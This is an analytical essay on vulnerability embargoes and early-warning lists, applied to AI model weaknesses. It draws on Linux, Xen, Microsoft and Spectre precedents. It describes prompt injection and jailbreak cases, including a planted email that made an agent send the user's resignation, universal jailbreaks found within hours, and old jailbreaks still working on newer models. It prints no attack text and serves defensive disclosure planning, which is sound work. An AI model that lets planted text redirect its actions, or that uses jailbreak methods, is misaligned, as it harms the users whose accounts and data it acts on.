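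Anthropic's selection of partners is open to the same objections. A small company that writes software used in hospitals may need the help more than Apple. Several partners are also Anthropic's customers, suppliers or competitors, so outsiders may wonder whether commercial ties influenced the choice. Including the Linux Foundation helps those who weren't invited, because they benefit from work on shared open-source code. It does less for software that only an excluded company maintains.

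### How much should size count?

Choosing members by size is attractive because one message to a large platform can protect millions of people. The model in the earlier section gives a rough idea of how large a member has to be to be worth admitting. With its first set of example values, adding a 21st member raises the chance of a leak by about 0.45 percentage points, which adds about 0.016 to the expected harm. The new member's users avoid three days of exposure, so admitting it lowers total harm if it serves more than about 0.5% of all users.

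Small hosts fail that test even as a group. A hundred of them with 0.1% of users each would avoid harm of 0.3 between them and add about 1.25 by making a leak more likely. Xen's decision to admit hosts of any size would therefore increase total harm, unless each small host's chance of leaking were below about one in a thousand. That is possible, since a small host may have two people who handle security, while a large company may have fifty who see the warning. During XSA-108 the team asked some applicants how many people would receive mail at the address they gave, but could not verify the answers.

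A deployer's size is also a poor guide when harm is unevenly spread. An assistant that can move money may put people at more risk with few users than a chatbot that can only reply with text does with millions. For prompt injection, a developer would do better to consider what the model can access in each deployer's product than to count users.

The competitive advantage is harder to deal with because it follows directly from the protection. If listed platforms are safe on publication day, customers have a reason to prefer them. Xen's answer was to let almost every competitor join. An AI developer with a few dozen cloud and software partners could do the same, but one with hundreds of thousands of business customers cannot. The larger developer can reduce the advantage by keeping the embargo short and forbidding members to advertise their early protection. It could also forbid members to protect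 their customers early, but that would leave those customers exposed for the sake of fairer competition, which doesn't seem worth it for them.

Listed platforms can protect their customers, as Cloudflare did during React2Shell even for those on its free plan, but this does little for organisations that run their own copies for privacy or to save money. Under Xen's rules, an organisation that runs 10,000 virtual machines for its own use gets no early warning, but a hosting company with 100 paying customers may. This makes sense if the aim is to protect third parties, but the larger organisation may well find it hard to accept. Always relying on platforms to protect everyone else also gives deployers a reason to give up their own servers and move to one of those platforms, which may not be what the developer intends.

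An intermediary doesn't help if it can't pass the warning on. In a separate Xen Project discussion about admitting national computer emergency teams, one participant asked what use it would be for the teams to know about a flaw if they couldn't tell their constituents. He suggested that they advise those constituents to apply for membership instead. With AI flaws, an intermediary might sometimes be able to pass on an instruction, such as switching off a feature for a week, without giving the reason.

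### A worked rule for a model developer

A developer could combine the more useful parts of these rules. The following version is an illustration and does not come from a published policy. An organisation may join if it meets all five conditions:

1. It controls something that it could change or prepare before publication, such as servers, a filter or the tools that a model can use.
2. It protects people outside its own organisation, and accounts for at least 0.5% of the model's users or of the harm an attack would probably cause.
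3. It has a public address for reporting flaws and a year's record of fixing them within 10 days.
4. It accepts the embargo terms and limits the warning to named people.
5. It applies in public, at a time when no embargo is in progress or by a date set before one begins.

Members would register which models and software they run, and would receive a warning only if they could act on it. The developer would publish its decisions with reasons, exclude its sales staff from making them, and ask members to reapply each year.

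Suppose the developer has two flaws to disclose. One is a prompt injection technique that takes over email assistants built on its hosted model. The other is a bug in a program it publishes for running its open-weight model.

| Applicant | Warned about the injection? | Warned about the program bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Yes | Yes, if it runs the program |
| Hospital | Not directly | Not directly |
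| Ten-person start-up | No | No |
| Host of open-weight models | Only if it offers assistants built on the hosted model | Yes |

The cloud platform clearly belongs on the list because it serves far more than 0.5% of users, can filter incoming text for its customers and has staff on duty at night. But being on the list should not entitle it to every warning. If it sells access to the hosted model but does not offer the open-weight program, its engineers have no use for the details of the bug in that program.

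The hospital has a good claim to an early warning, because an assistant that reads patients' letters could do serious harm if an attacker controlled it. The hospital could also act on the warning by stopping the assistant from sending anything. But many hospitals have the same claim, and if each had a 0.5% chance of leaking, warning 500 of them would make a leak about 92% likely within the week. The developer would do better to warn the platform that supplies the assistant, or a health-sector body that may tell hospitals to turn off outgoing messages until a given date. That instruction would hint at the flaw, so the body should probably send it only a day or so before publication. A hospital that built its own assistant and has no such body would have to wait for the public advisory.

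The start-up may be able to change its product within an hour, faster than the hospital or even the cloud platform, but it fails the second condition because warning it early would protect few people. The developer can email it when the advisory appears. If the start-up instead made a plug-in that thousands of companies had installed, it would be a software supplier whose fix protected all of them, and having only ten employees would be no reason to exclude it.

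Whether the host of open-weight models qualifies for early warning depends on what it does. If it runs models on its own servers for paying customers, it can test and install the corrected program, so it qualifies just as a small cloud platform does. If it only offers model files for download, it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. It might prepare to replace the files or add a notice, but the developer could send it that material on publication day with little harm from the delay.

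The host may also sell access to the developer's own open-weight model for less than the developer charges. The developer would then be deciding whether a competitor's customers get early protection, and could refuse for a vague reason such as the maturity of the host's security. Under the published conditions, the host could cite its record of fixes and its share of users, and ask why a larger partner that had been slower to fix flaws was admitted.

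## Setting the embargo and handling leaks

An embargo's terms set how long members must stay silent, whom they may tell, and what they must do if the information leaks. The Linux distributors' list has detailed written terms, and fifteen years of use have shown where they cause problems.

### The Linux list's terms

Openwall allows an embargo of at most 14 days, counted from the first message to the list, and prefers less than seven. It considers one day a reasonable minimum, though in extreme cases a few hours' notice may still help. Whoever reports the flaw proposes a publication date in the first message. *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* (Solar Designer, 2012) gave a maximum of 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that publication would fall early in a week. The current rules don't include this extension.

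Only people on a member's team who need the information to prepare the fix may have it, and they must first agree to the same terms. Solar Designer (2017) wrote this rule down after years in which members had mostly taken it for granted. Members may not share the information with the rest of their company or with customers, or even hint at the flaw. Shipping an unexplained fix early counts as a hint. Thadeu Lima de Souza Cascardo of Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, pointed out that attackers can see exactly where to look when a kernel update contains a single unexplained change.

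When the embargo ends, the reporter must post to oss-security, a public mailing list, with enough detail for non-members to fix the flaw. This matters most to the distributions that failed the membership criteria. Reporters who gave the private list an exploit may hold it back at first, but Openwall encourages them to publish it within 1 to 30 days of the advisory. The delay should roughly match the time others would need to write their own exploit. For a 2019 flaw in the mail server Exim, where an exploit looked easy to write, the parties agreed on a delay of 24 hours.

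Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, gives two reasons to publish exploits. First, distributors outside the list need them to test their own fixes, and researchers use them to look for related flaws. Second, unpublished exploits make members' mailboxes worth breaking into. He argues that an unnoticed break-in is worse than publication, because only attackers benefit. The same risk arises when a developer sends forty deployers the full text of a working prompt injection. Attackers then have forty more places to steal it from, and most of the deployers could have acted on a description.

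Openwall (2026) counts 139 reports to the list from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days and a mean of 8.6. Twenty exceeded the 14-day limit, eleven of them by less than a day. The other nine ran from 17 to 58 days, though two of those flaws had already appeared elsewhere. The longest embargo concerned software that starts a computer. Its reporter had asked for 90 days, and the posting that ended the embargo dismissed the report as "AI slop", so the delay probably harmed nobody. The delay to a kernel flaw is more worrying, since the flaw was due for publication on 31 March but reached the public list only on 7 May. A written maximum works only if somebody tracks the deadlines, and on this list volunteers do that.

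### Two clocks

According to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, the kernel's own security team prefers to release a fix as soon as it exists, but may hold it for up to seven days, or exceptionally 14, to allow for testing and large rollouts. That period starts when a robust fix is ready, whereas the distributors' 14 days start with the first message, whether or not there is a fix.

Suppose a researcher tells both groups on day 0.

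| Fix ready | Kernel team's normal latest release | Distributors' latest publication | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | Day 10 | Day 14 | No conflict |
| Day 12 | Day 19 | Day 14 | Two days to test and roll out the fix |
| Day 20 | Day 27 | Day 14 | The flaw is public six days before a fix exists |

The distributors' deadline is meant to ensure that flaws eventually become public. Cascardo (2022) noted that the kernel team never has to disclose a flaw, because it leaves that decision to the reporter, who may never disclose it. Jason Donenfeld, whom Cascardo was answering, valued the distributors' list because a report sent there eventually had to be disclosed.

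The distributors' list and the kernel developers first clashed over a separate question, whether a flaw is still secret once its fix is public. The list treated a public fix as disclosure. Kernel developers customarily publish a fix without mentioning security and expect others to keep quiet about its significance for a while. In February 2022, someone who had already reported a kernel flaw to the list planned to ignore its rules. A kernel maintainer then said he had sent the reporter there despite the reporter's objections, expecting the members to be reasonable and not enforce the rules.

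In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel* (Solar Designer, 2022), the list's administrator presented the problem to the public list with several options, including an exception for the kernel, strict enforcement, refusing kernel reports and closing linux-distros. He liked none of them. On 24 May he added the exception, which now covers kernel flaws that the security team is handling or has very recently handled. Flaws that the curl project rates low or medium have since received an exception too.

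Donenfeld had argued that delaying the announcement only helps companies manage their publicity, since attackers read the public record of code changes. Cascardo (2022) replied that distributors also need time for testing. They cannot all release every kernel fix every week, and if they rush out hundreds of changes to hide one, they may break something else. Several distributors overlooked the unannounced fix for Copy Fail for four weeks, which suggests a problem with secrecy that neither man dwelt on.

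The deadlines themselves came into dispute in 2023, during the handling of a kernel flaw called StackRot. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the kernel team particularly disliked that the 14-day limit ran even without a fix. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected to the rule on publishing exploits, which at that time allowed only seven days after the advisory, and thought the reporter alone should decide. Most of the practical trouble had been avoided with StackRot, but the argument, coming after earlier frustrations, led the kernel team to change its documentation. The new text told reporters never to contact the distributors' list before discussing the flaw with the team, and added that the list's rules did nothing to fix security problems. Solar Designer accepted the instruction but disputed the remark about the rules.

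He then proposed allowing up to 30 days for exploits. The list relaxed its rules that September. In October, the kernel developer Willy Tarreau rewrote the kernel's guidance in a patch, *Documentation* (Tarreau, 2023), which removed the remark and explained the two timelines. Under the new guidance, reporters should contact the distributors only after the maintainers have accepted a fix.

This makes the two time limits compatible without changing either. If the distributors first hear of the flaw when the fix is ready, both periods start at about the same time, and the kernel team's seven days fall within the distributors' 14. But somebody has to remember to send the second message, and nobody did for Copy Fail.

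Some flaws take far longer to fix. Solar Designer estimates that flaws in processor chips are kept secret for three to twelve months or more. He is glad that almost none of them have come to his list early, but he doesn't want them kept off it. The finder of Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD processors, told the list two days before publication in July 2023, and Solar Designer (2023) wrote that members appreciated even that much notice over a weekend. He would have preferred about a week's notice, with a final date.

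A model developer can do the same. It can keep the group small while it works on a fix or mitigation, for as long as that takes, and start the deployers' embargo only when there is something for them to do. The end date should then be final. Otherwise members of the list may ask for extensions, as one did during Xen's XSA-7, and each extension makes deployers outside the list wait longer.

### Proven leaks and suspected ones

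Vendor-sec, a closed mailing list that preceded the present Linux list, ended in March 2011 because of a break-in. Its moderator, Marcus Meissner of SUSE, announced on 3 March that he had found an intruder's back door on the server the week before (Meissner (2011), in *Vendor-sec host compromised, shut down*). A timestamp pointed to 20 January, about five weeks before he noticed, but the intruder might have been there longer. Meissner thought the intruder had likely read the list's mail. He had disabled the back door but did not know how the intruder had got in, and he left the server running.

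The attacker read the announcement, broke in again and destroyed the server's installation. In a second message a few hours later, Meissner declared the list "dead and gone". The break-in and the destruction are certain, and the attacker probably read the list's mail, but it is unknown whether anybody used a stolen flaw. Meissner had also worried that any of the 80 to 100 people who received the mail could have leaked it. The successor list encrypts each message separately for every recipient, which protects messages on the server but not in a member's mailbox.

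In 2012 Microsoft blamed a leak on a member of its Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives makers of security products advance details of flaws so that they can prepare detection. On 13 March Microsoft fixed a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere, and within days code that triggered the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised data from his own confidential report in the code. Microsoft said the code appeared to match what it had given its partners. In May it announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, had broken its confidentiality agreement, and removed it from the programme. Microsoft published little of its evidence. The code could crash a computer but not take it over, and because it appeared after the fix, it mostly endangered people who had not yet updated.

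In May 2025, a researcher demonstrated flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, at a hacking contest. According to the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, Microsoft began briefing members of MAPP, its program for giving security companies early notice of flaws, in late June. Microsoft released fixes on 8 July and later dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a MAPP member had leaked the details.

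The timing fits either a leak or independent discovery. In August Microsoft said it would stop sending exploit code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those members would instead receive a general written description when the fix came out. Microsoft did not disclose what its investigation had found.

The restriction was therefore based on the risk created by the members' legal position, without proof that any company was at fault. This is defensible, because a company cannot promise secrecy if its government may demand the details. But it also denies early protection to customers of Chinese security firms that had never leaked anything.

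In a more recent case, an apparent leak may have come from public information. Dirty Frag is a pair of Linux kernel flaws that together give an ordinary user full control of a machine. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported them to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the networking developers' public mailing list. On 7 May he told the distributors' list and proposed a five-day embargo, but it lasted only four hours because somebody else had published an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim released his full account the same day, while one flaw was still unpatched. The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* quotes his statement that the embargo "has currently been broken" and adds that nobody knew who had published the exploit.

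That evening a researcher calling himself SiCk wrote to oss-security about his own published exploit (SiCk, 2026, in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*). He said he had built it from the fix, which was already in a public code repository, and had received nothing from inside the embargo. Nobody seems to have confirmed his account independently, and he spoke only for his own exploit. Still, his account matches what Donenfeld had warned of in 2022. The distributors had known for four hours, but anyone reading the networking developers' code changes could have started earlier.

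### Why the leak rate is hard to know

Openwall's 2026 table lists planned publication dates, and at least five of the 139 embargoes (3.6%) ended earlier than planned. One, on a kernel flaw, lasted about three and a half hours instead of almost six days. Another, on a set of command-line tools, ended after a day because the flaw was already public. The 3.6% is not a leak rate, because the table mostly does not record why an embargo ended early, and some of the five probably ended because someone else found the flaw or a fix became public.

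The larger error is undercounting. A leak is recorded only if somebody notices it, usually because an exploit appears in public. An attacker who buys a warning from a member's employee and uses it against three companies may never be noticed. If only one leak in three is noticed, the true rate is three times the observed one, but nobody knows whether one in three is close to the real fraction. So even if every recorded leak was genuine, counting them gives only a lower limit on the true rate.

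The leak formula in the earlier section also doesn't fit break-ins, because it treats each warning as a separate risk and assumes that leaks happen, on average, halfway through the embargo. An intruder in a mailbox can read each new warning on the day it arrives. With the formula's example values, a leak on the first day of a seven-day embargo causes 7 units of harm, compared with 3.5 for the average leak. Members can limit the damage by deleting old warnings and sending only what recipients need, which is another reason to leave exploits out.

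### When other people find the same flaw

In spring 2026, open-source maintainers began to argue that AI tools had made it routine for different people to find the same flaw independently. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, opened the debate on 28 April with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). He described an unending stream of reports from people who search code with large language models (LLMs). He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found this way, and to stop pretending that an embargo had any point.

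The next day Stanley gave three practical reasons. OpenStack normally keeps reports secret for up to 90 days, and managing so many in private was leading to accidents that broke embargoes. Developers under pressure were also pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. And if the reports were public, more volunteers could help.

The best evidence for his suspicion came from Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography software at Red Hat. He said that several independent groups using LLMs had reported the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Bachmeyer (2026), writing in the same discussion, concluded that maintainers should refuse embargoes on such flaws, because a criminal with the same tool would not send a duplicate report. He also argued that secrecy slows the work, so an embargo can delay the patch. According to Coopersmith (2026), who works at Oracle, the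 kernel's developers and the maintainers of the internet-address programs BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS seemed to be reaching similar conclusions.

Stanley's colleagues defended embargoes with three arguments. Some AI companies promise business customers that what they type will not reach other customers. New data takes about six months to enter a public model, far longer than any OpenStack embargo. And AI tools are slow and expensive, so anyone could repeat a finding only in the sense that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. The first two arguments address the worry that a model will repeat a secret report, but not the possibility that two researchers will independently find the same flaw by running the same model over the same code. The third does address that possibility, but it looks weak for Copy Fail, which an AI tool found in about an hour once an expert had suggested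 where to look.

ROI AI (2026), a company that uses AI to find and report flaws, defended private handling more bluntly, arguing that publishing reports puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. It had sent about a dozen flaws to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. This is weak evidence that nobody else had found them, since Bachmeyer says many maintainers no longer answer AI-generated reports, and the company has a product to promote. More convincingly, ROI AI later said it would not have reported a serious OpenStack flaw had it known that the project would make it public. Other researchers may also withhold reports for this reason, leaving flaws unfixed for others to find.

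Much of this disagreement concerns the weeks in which maintainers write a fix. The case against giving distributors a few days' notice once a fix exists is weaker. At the earlier model's high rediscovery figure, b = 0.3, a seven-day embargo with 20 members does more harm than good, but a three-day embargo adds about 1.0 of harm and avoids 2.1. Some projects already give such short notice. ISC gave the distributors' list between 1.1 and 1.8 days' notice of BIND's flaws on each of six occasions in 2026, and Unbound's maintainers gave about two days.

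The Linux kernel developers went furthest. On 29 April, Tarreau wrote that he was increasingly treating AI-found flaws as already public (Tarreau, 2026). On 6 May, Torvalds proposed making this a rule, in a message that Peisach (2026) quotes. The rule came in with Linux 7.1 in mid-May, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. The kernel documentation now tells anyone who found a bug with the help of AI to "treat it as public" because, in the security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at about the same time, often on the same day.

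Under the rule, the reporter must still leave out the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, and say only that one is available, so that maintainers can ask for it privately. According to the same document, AI tools can often write a reproducer, so withholding it may not delay a capable attacker for long. Because the kernel project releases fixes for public bugs immediately, the fix for an AI-found bug gets no seven-day delay.

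Private notice of kernel flaws has nevertheless continued. The distributors' list received ten kernel reports between June and October, and Openwall's table shows embargoes of two to seven days, typically five. Earlier in the year, kernel embargoes ranged from a few hours to almost 50 days. The new rule may have helped shorten them, but the table does not identify which flaws people found with AI, and embargoes are also shorter when reporters wait for a fix before writing to the list. The kernel's developers, at least, seem to have ended up with short notice for some flaws and none for others.

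A model developer can apply the same test to a jailbreak or a prompt injection technique by asking how the finder got it. If an automated attack tool that anyone can run produced it in an afternoon, others probably have it too, and the developer can justify only about a day's notice. A technique that took a specialist team months might reasonably stay private for a week.

### What to do when a leak is suspected

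Suppose the developer in the previous section warns its listed deployers on Monday about the injection that takes over email assistants, and plans to publish on Wednesday. On Tuesday morning, somebody posts what looks like the same technique on a forum. The procedure below is an illustration based on the cases above. The developer should agree on it with the deployers beforehand, because there will be no time to negotiate once something leaks.

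1. **Confirm that the secret is out.** One person with the authority to end the embargo compares the post with the warning and tries the technique on the model. Who posted it can wait. If the post only hints that something is wrong, the developer can keep the Wednesday date and watch the forum. If the technique works, the embargo is over. The Linux list likewise frees its members once others have published substantially everything. A developer that can't settle the question within a few hours should assume the worst, since a false alarm costs the members one day of preparation. If it suspects that an intruder is reading the list's mail, it should take the server offline before announcing anything and reach members by telephone. Meissner's attacker learned from the announcement that he had been discovered.

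2. **Publish early.** The developer should have written the advisory before it sent the first warning, so that only the date needs changing. Kim published four hours after telling the distributors, with one of his flaws unpatched. An advisory can go out with a mitigation alone and say when the fix is due.

3. **Send everyone the mitigation.** Listed and unlisted deployers should get it in the same hour. Here it is an instruction to make the assistant ask a person before it sends any message, which the hospital and the ten-person start-up can follow as well as the cloud platform can. The developer should also lift any limits on what members may install or tell their customers. The notice should leave out the injection text, even though it is on a forum, because many attackers won't have seen it there.

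4. **Investigate.** The first thing to check is whether the information was already available, for example in a public code change, a published filter rule or another researcher's report. If that doesn't explain it, each member should say who received the warning, when, and what they did with it. The Linux list requires a member that has leaked to tell the reporter and the list urgently, to find out how far the information went, and to explain how it will prevent a repeat. The developer could have sent each member slightly different wording, which would help to trace a copied text, though a careful leaker would rewrite it. It should publish the outcome, including "we could not establish the source" if that is the truth.

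5. **Remove a member that broke the terms or hid a leak.** The Linux list's rules set no penalty. Microsoft expelled a company in 2012 after identifying a breach, and a developer should want comparable evidence before it does the same. Expelling a member that promptly reported its own accident would be a mistake, because the next member to make one would keep quiet. If there is only suspicion, the developer can send the member less. For the next injection it might say only that outgoing messages should be switched off until Thursday.

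Removing a member also harms people who had nothing to do with the leak. If the member is a large cloud platform, its customers will have no protection on the day the next flaw becomes public. While the platform's membership is suspended, the developer can keep telling it what to do about new flaws without sharing the details, and can readmit it once it shows what it has changed.

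## When a model weakness has no fix

An embargo normally ends when the flaw is fixed, but many model weaknesses are never fixed, so the people keeping them secret have no obvious date for disclosing them.

### Why no end date arrives

David C compares a model under prompt injection to a deputy whom a stranger talks into misusing his authority. Programmers can usually fix this kind of flaw in ordinary software, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". Developers can train it to give their instructions priority, or mark which text comes from outside, but he expects these measures only to reduce the risk. He also distrusts filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may be a poor use for a language model.

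OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. Atlas is a browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI trained another model to attack the agent. The attacking model could try each idea in a simulator and see how the agent reasoned before settling on an attack, and it found strategies that were new to both OpenAI's human testers and outside reports. In one test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks, gave the new version to all Atlas users, and plans to keep repeating the process.

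National cyber agencies also plan for a lasting risk. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five other agencies released guidance on AI agents. The six agencies are from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They write that controls on what an agent reads can "partially mitigate" common risks. They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and give no date or test after which organisations could be less cautious.

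Jailbreaks have no end date for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* acknowledges that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that somebody will probably find universal ones. According to CNAS, a model learns the line between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, and no set of examples defines that line exactly. Better examples make the gaps harder to find. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that over 1,700 hours of attempts on its new classifiers had produced no universal jailbreak, but that vulnerabilities remained. A stronger attack method appeared the next month, and in April Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These results concern different companies' models, so they don't show how much attackers improved. But a developer that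 had judged a technique hard to find in January might have needed to reconsider by spring.

Old jailbreaks can also keep working on newer models. 0DIN, a bounty programme for jailbreaks, tried the techniques in its catalogue on three Claude models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. 0DIN expected the last figure to rise, because the suspension cut its tests short, and it has an interest in showing that its catalogue is useful. Still, the fall is large enough to suggest that a new model is a partial fix for the old one's jailbreaks.

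The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw the copies people already have. Someone who wants harmful answers will keep the old version and can often retrain it to stop refusing altogether, so keeping a jailbreak of such a model secret protects very little. But honest deployers also run old copies, and they still need to hear about prompt injection flaws.

People in the field have known since 2022 that language models may obey planted text, so a developer can usually keep secret only a particular text that currently works reliably. If the model is hosted, the developer can often block that text and publish afterwards, as OpenAI did with Atlas. An embargo on the text can then have an end date even though the weakness remains. The situation is more difficult when the attack returns in different wording after a block, or when the developer has no way to reach the copies of the model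 that are at risk.

### The harm model without protection

The earlier model of harm assumed that listed deployers could protect their users within a few days. Suppose instead that nobody can do anything. Once the weakness is public, attackers cause harm of a every day from then on. Keeping it secret for d days avoids a·d of harm, but adds b·d from independent rediscovery and P·a·d/2 from leaks. The delay is therefore worth

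d(a − b − P·a/2)

With the earlier example values (a = 1, b = 0.02, and a list of 20 members with a 9.5% chance of a leak), each day of secrecy is worth about 0.93, and a week about 6.5. The value is proportional to the length of the delay, so if one day of secrecy is worth having, a year is too, and the developer never has a reason to publish under this formula.

In practice the chance of a leak grows with time. If each of the 20 members has a 0.5% chance of leaking in any week, the secret lasts about ten weeks on average. The developer can avoid this risk by having no list. Each day of secrecy is then worth 0.98, and a list would reduce the total value over a week by about 0.33 for no benefit.

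An early-warning list makes sense only if its members can reduce their users' exposure. Let c be the share of the harm that a deployer's precautions prevent. If the members serve 70% of users and need three days to take precautions, the warning avoids harm of 0.7 × 3 × c when the weakness becomes public. This exceeds the list's expected harm from leaks, 0.33, once c is above roughly 16%. For a jailbreak of a hosted model, c is close to zero because attackers can switch deployers, but it may be much higher for prompt injection.

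### What deployers can do, and what time does

Deployers can take several precautions against planted text without knowing its exact wording. David C recommends a rule, taken from an online discussion among programmers, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that opens a stranger's email would then lose its access to the company's files. He also advises logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. The six agencies want the system's designers, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. They also want systems to cut an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need and to give it narrow instructions. As a last resort, a deployer can withdraw the feature.

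A careful deployer would already have taken most of these precautions. Many deployers won't have, because each precaution makes the product less useful and the danger seems remote. A specific warning gives them a reason to act, but an embargo limits that warning to the listed deployers until publication.

With precautions, the daily harm after publication falls from a to a(1 − c). The daily harm during secrecy rises over time as an attacker becomes more likely to have found the weakness. The earlier figure of b = 0.02 was an average over a seven-day embargo, which implies a discovery chance of about 0.6% a day if that chance is constant. The chance that somebody has found the weakness is then about 16% after a month, 40% after three months and 88% after a year. Secrecy should end on the day when its expected daily harm, which is that chance multiplied by a, exceeds a(1 − c).

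| Share of harm that precautions prevent (c) | Best day to publish if the weakness is hard to find (b averages 0.02 in the first week) | Best day if it is easy to find (b averages 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| 50% | About day 120 | About day 7 |
| 70% | About day 62 | Day 3 or 4 |
| 90% | About day 18 | About day 1 |

The table uses hypothetical numbers and makes the strong assumption that a single attacker who finds the weakness does as much harm as all attackers together would after publication. A small group may do far less. If it does a fifth as much, secrecy remains the better choice unless precautions prevent more than 80% of the harm. The developer of a hosted model can also search its records for the technique and publish as soon as it finds someone using it, which makes a long silence less dangerous. Nobody can search downloaded copies of an open-weight model this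 way.

The harm from publication may also shrink by itself. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale, like Anthropic's, measures a jailbreak against the other tools available. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* points out that the same score will therefore mean something different in 2028 than in 2026. Once other models do the same work without a jailbreak, the developer has no safety reason to keep the jailbreak secret. This may be the closest thing a jailbreak has to an end date, though it comes because attackers have the capability elsewhere.

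The formula also leaves out customers' freedom to choose. A hospital buying an email assistant would want to know how widely models differed in Gray Swan's tests of planted instructions. If developers kept every unfixable weakness secret, the hospital couldn't tell a resistant model from a vulnerable one, and developers would have less reason to spend money on resistance.

The formula also doesn't account for the interests of whoever fills in the numbers. The developer usually estimates how hard a weakness is to find and how much deployers could do about it, and it may lose customers if the weakness is published. Unlike the software vendors that Arora and his colleagues studied, a model developer may have no patch to hurry out, but public pressure can still lead it to ship safer default settings or stop selling a feature for sensitive work. It would be unwise to let a company use this formula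 on its own weaknesses unless someone outside checks the values, because the result will tend to favor the silence that the company would prefer anyway.

### Spectre and Meltdown

The nearest precedent in computing is a pair of processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will need next and does the work early. In 2017 researchers discovered that wrong guesses leave traces, which a hostile program can use to work out data it should never see, such as passwords. Meltdown affected mainly Intel chips, while Spectre affected nearly all modern processors. Nobody could remove the cause from chips already in use.

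Google's Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about the processor flaws on 1 June 2017. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, but it extended this deadline twice, finally to 9 January 2018. In the meantime, the chipmakers, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and a group of Linux developers prepared mitigations, mostly changes to operating systems. Some of the Linux work was public, and in late December an AMD engineer explained publicly why AMD's chips did not need one of the changes. Journalists at The Register worked out the general nature of the problem on 2 January. The researchers published the next day, 216 days after the first report and six days before the agreed date.

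By then at least two other teams had found Meltdown independently. At the rate assumed for a hard-to-find weakness, the chance of this happening within 216 days is about 71%, so the formula's example value is not unreasonable. All the teams reported their findings, and Intel said it knew of no attacks.

The choice of who to tell early caused more trouble than the length of the embargo. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. In letters to Congress that February, Google's parent company Alphabet said it had left the chipmakers to decide whether to tell officials. Intel said it had not told them because it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. It notified US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, only on 3 January, when the flaws were already public. Smaller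 cloud companies such as Joyent also had no advance notice, and had to do in days the work that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been doing for months. CERT/CC, which had apparently had no chance to discuss the mitigations with the companies writing them, at first advised people to replace their processors but soon withdrew the advice.

The mitigations caused problems even after seven months of preparation. Microsoft paused a Windows update that had stopped some AMD machines from starting. On 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing one of its updates because it caused unexpected restarts. Some of the changes also slowed computers, slightly for most home users but noticeably for certain servers. Later chips fixed Meltdown, but Spectre has been more persistent. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich published an attack called Retbleed, which bypassed one of the main defences against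 Spectre on some processors.

Several parts of this history apply to models. One weakness can affect many companies' products, and a defence against one form of it may fail against the next. A mitigation often burdens people who did not design it. Fable 5's new classifier, for example, blocked more of its users' harmless requests. A small circle also misses problems that a wider group of testers would notice. A small firm that offers an email assistant could fairly make the same complaint as the smaller hosts, since its customers are in the same danger as those of a large platform.

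The embargo's length is much harder to carry over to AI models. Engineers spent those months writing new mitigations, which the large cloud companies could then install without customers having to do anything. Deployers of a hosted model have no similar work to do against a jailbreak. Precautions against prompt injection already exist, and a deployer can often switch them on in a day. A developer might reasonably ask for several weeks to retrain a model against a new technique, but few deployers would need to know during that time.

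Turning the published research on Spectre into a practical attack took considerable skill, whereas anyone can copy a jailbreak. But publishing Spectre revealed a new kind of attack, while a new injection text is another example of a well-known kind. Publishing the text of a jailbreak or injection may therefore do more harm in the first week than publishing Spectre did, and publishing a general description may do less.

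### Who has heard first about transferable jailbreaks

Developers have some practice in warning each other about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described attacks they had found using open-weight models. Some also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. The researchers told the companies hosting those models before publishing, and expected some of the printed examples to stop working as a result. But they doubted whether anyone could deal with the underlying problem, and released their code. In June 2026 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever dealt with that class of attack, though he thought its newer classifiers were relevant. A private warning period set to end when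 the whole class was fixed might still have been running three years later.

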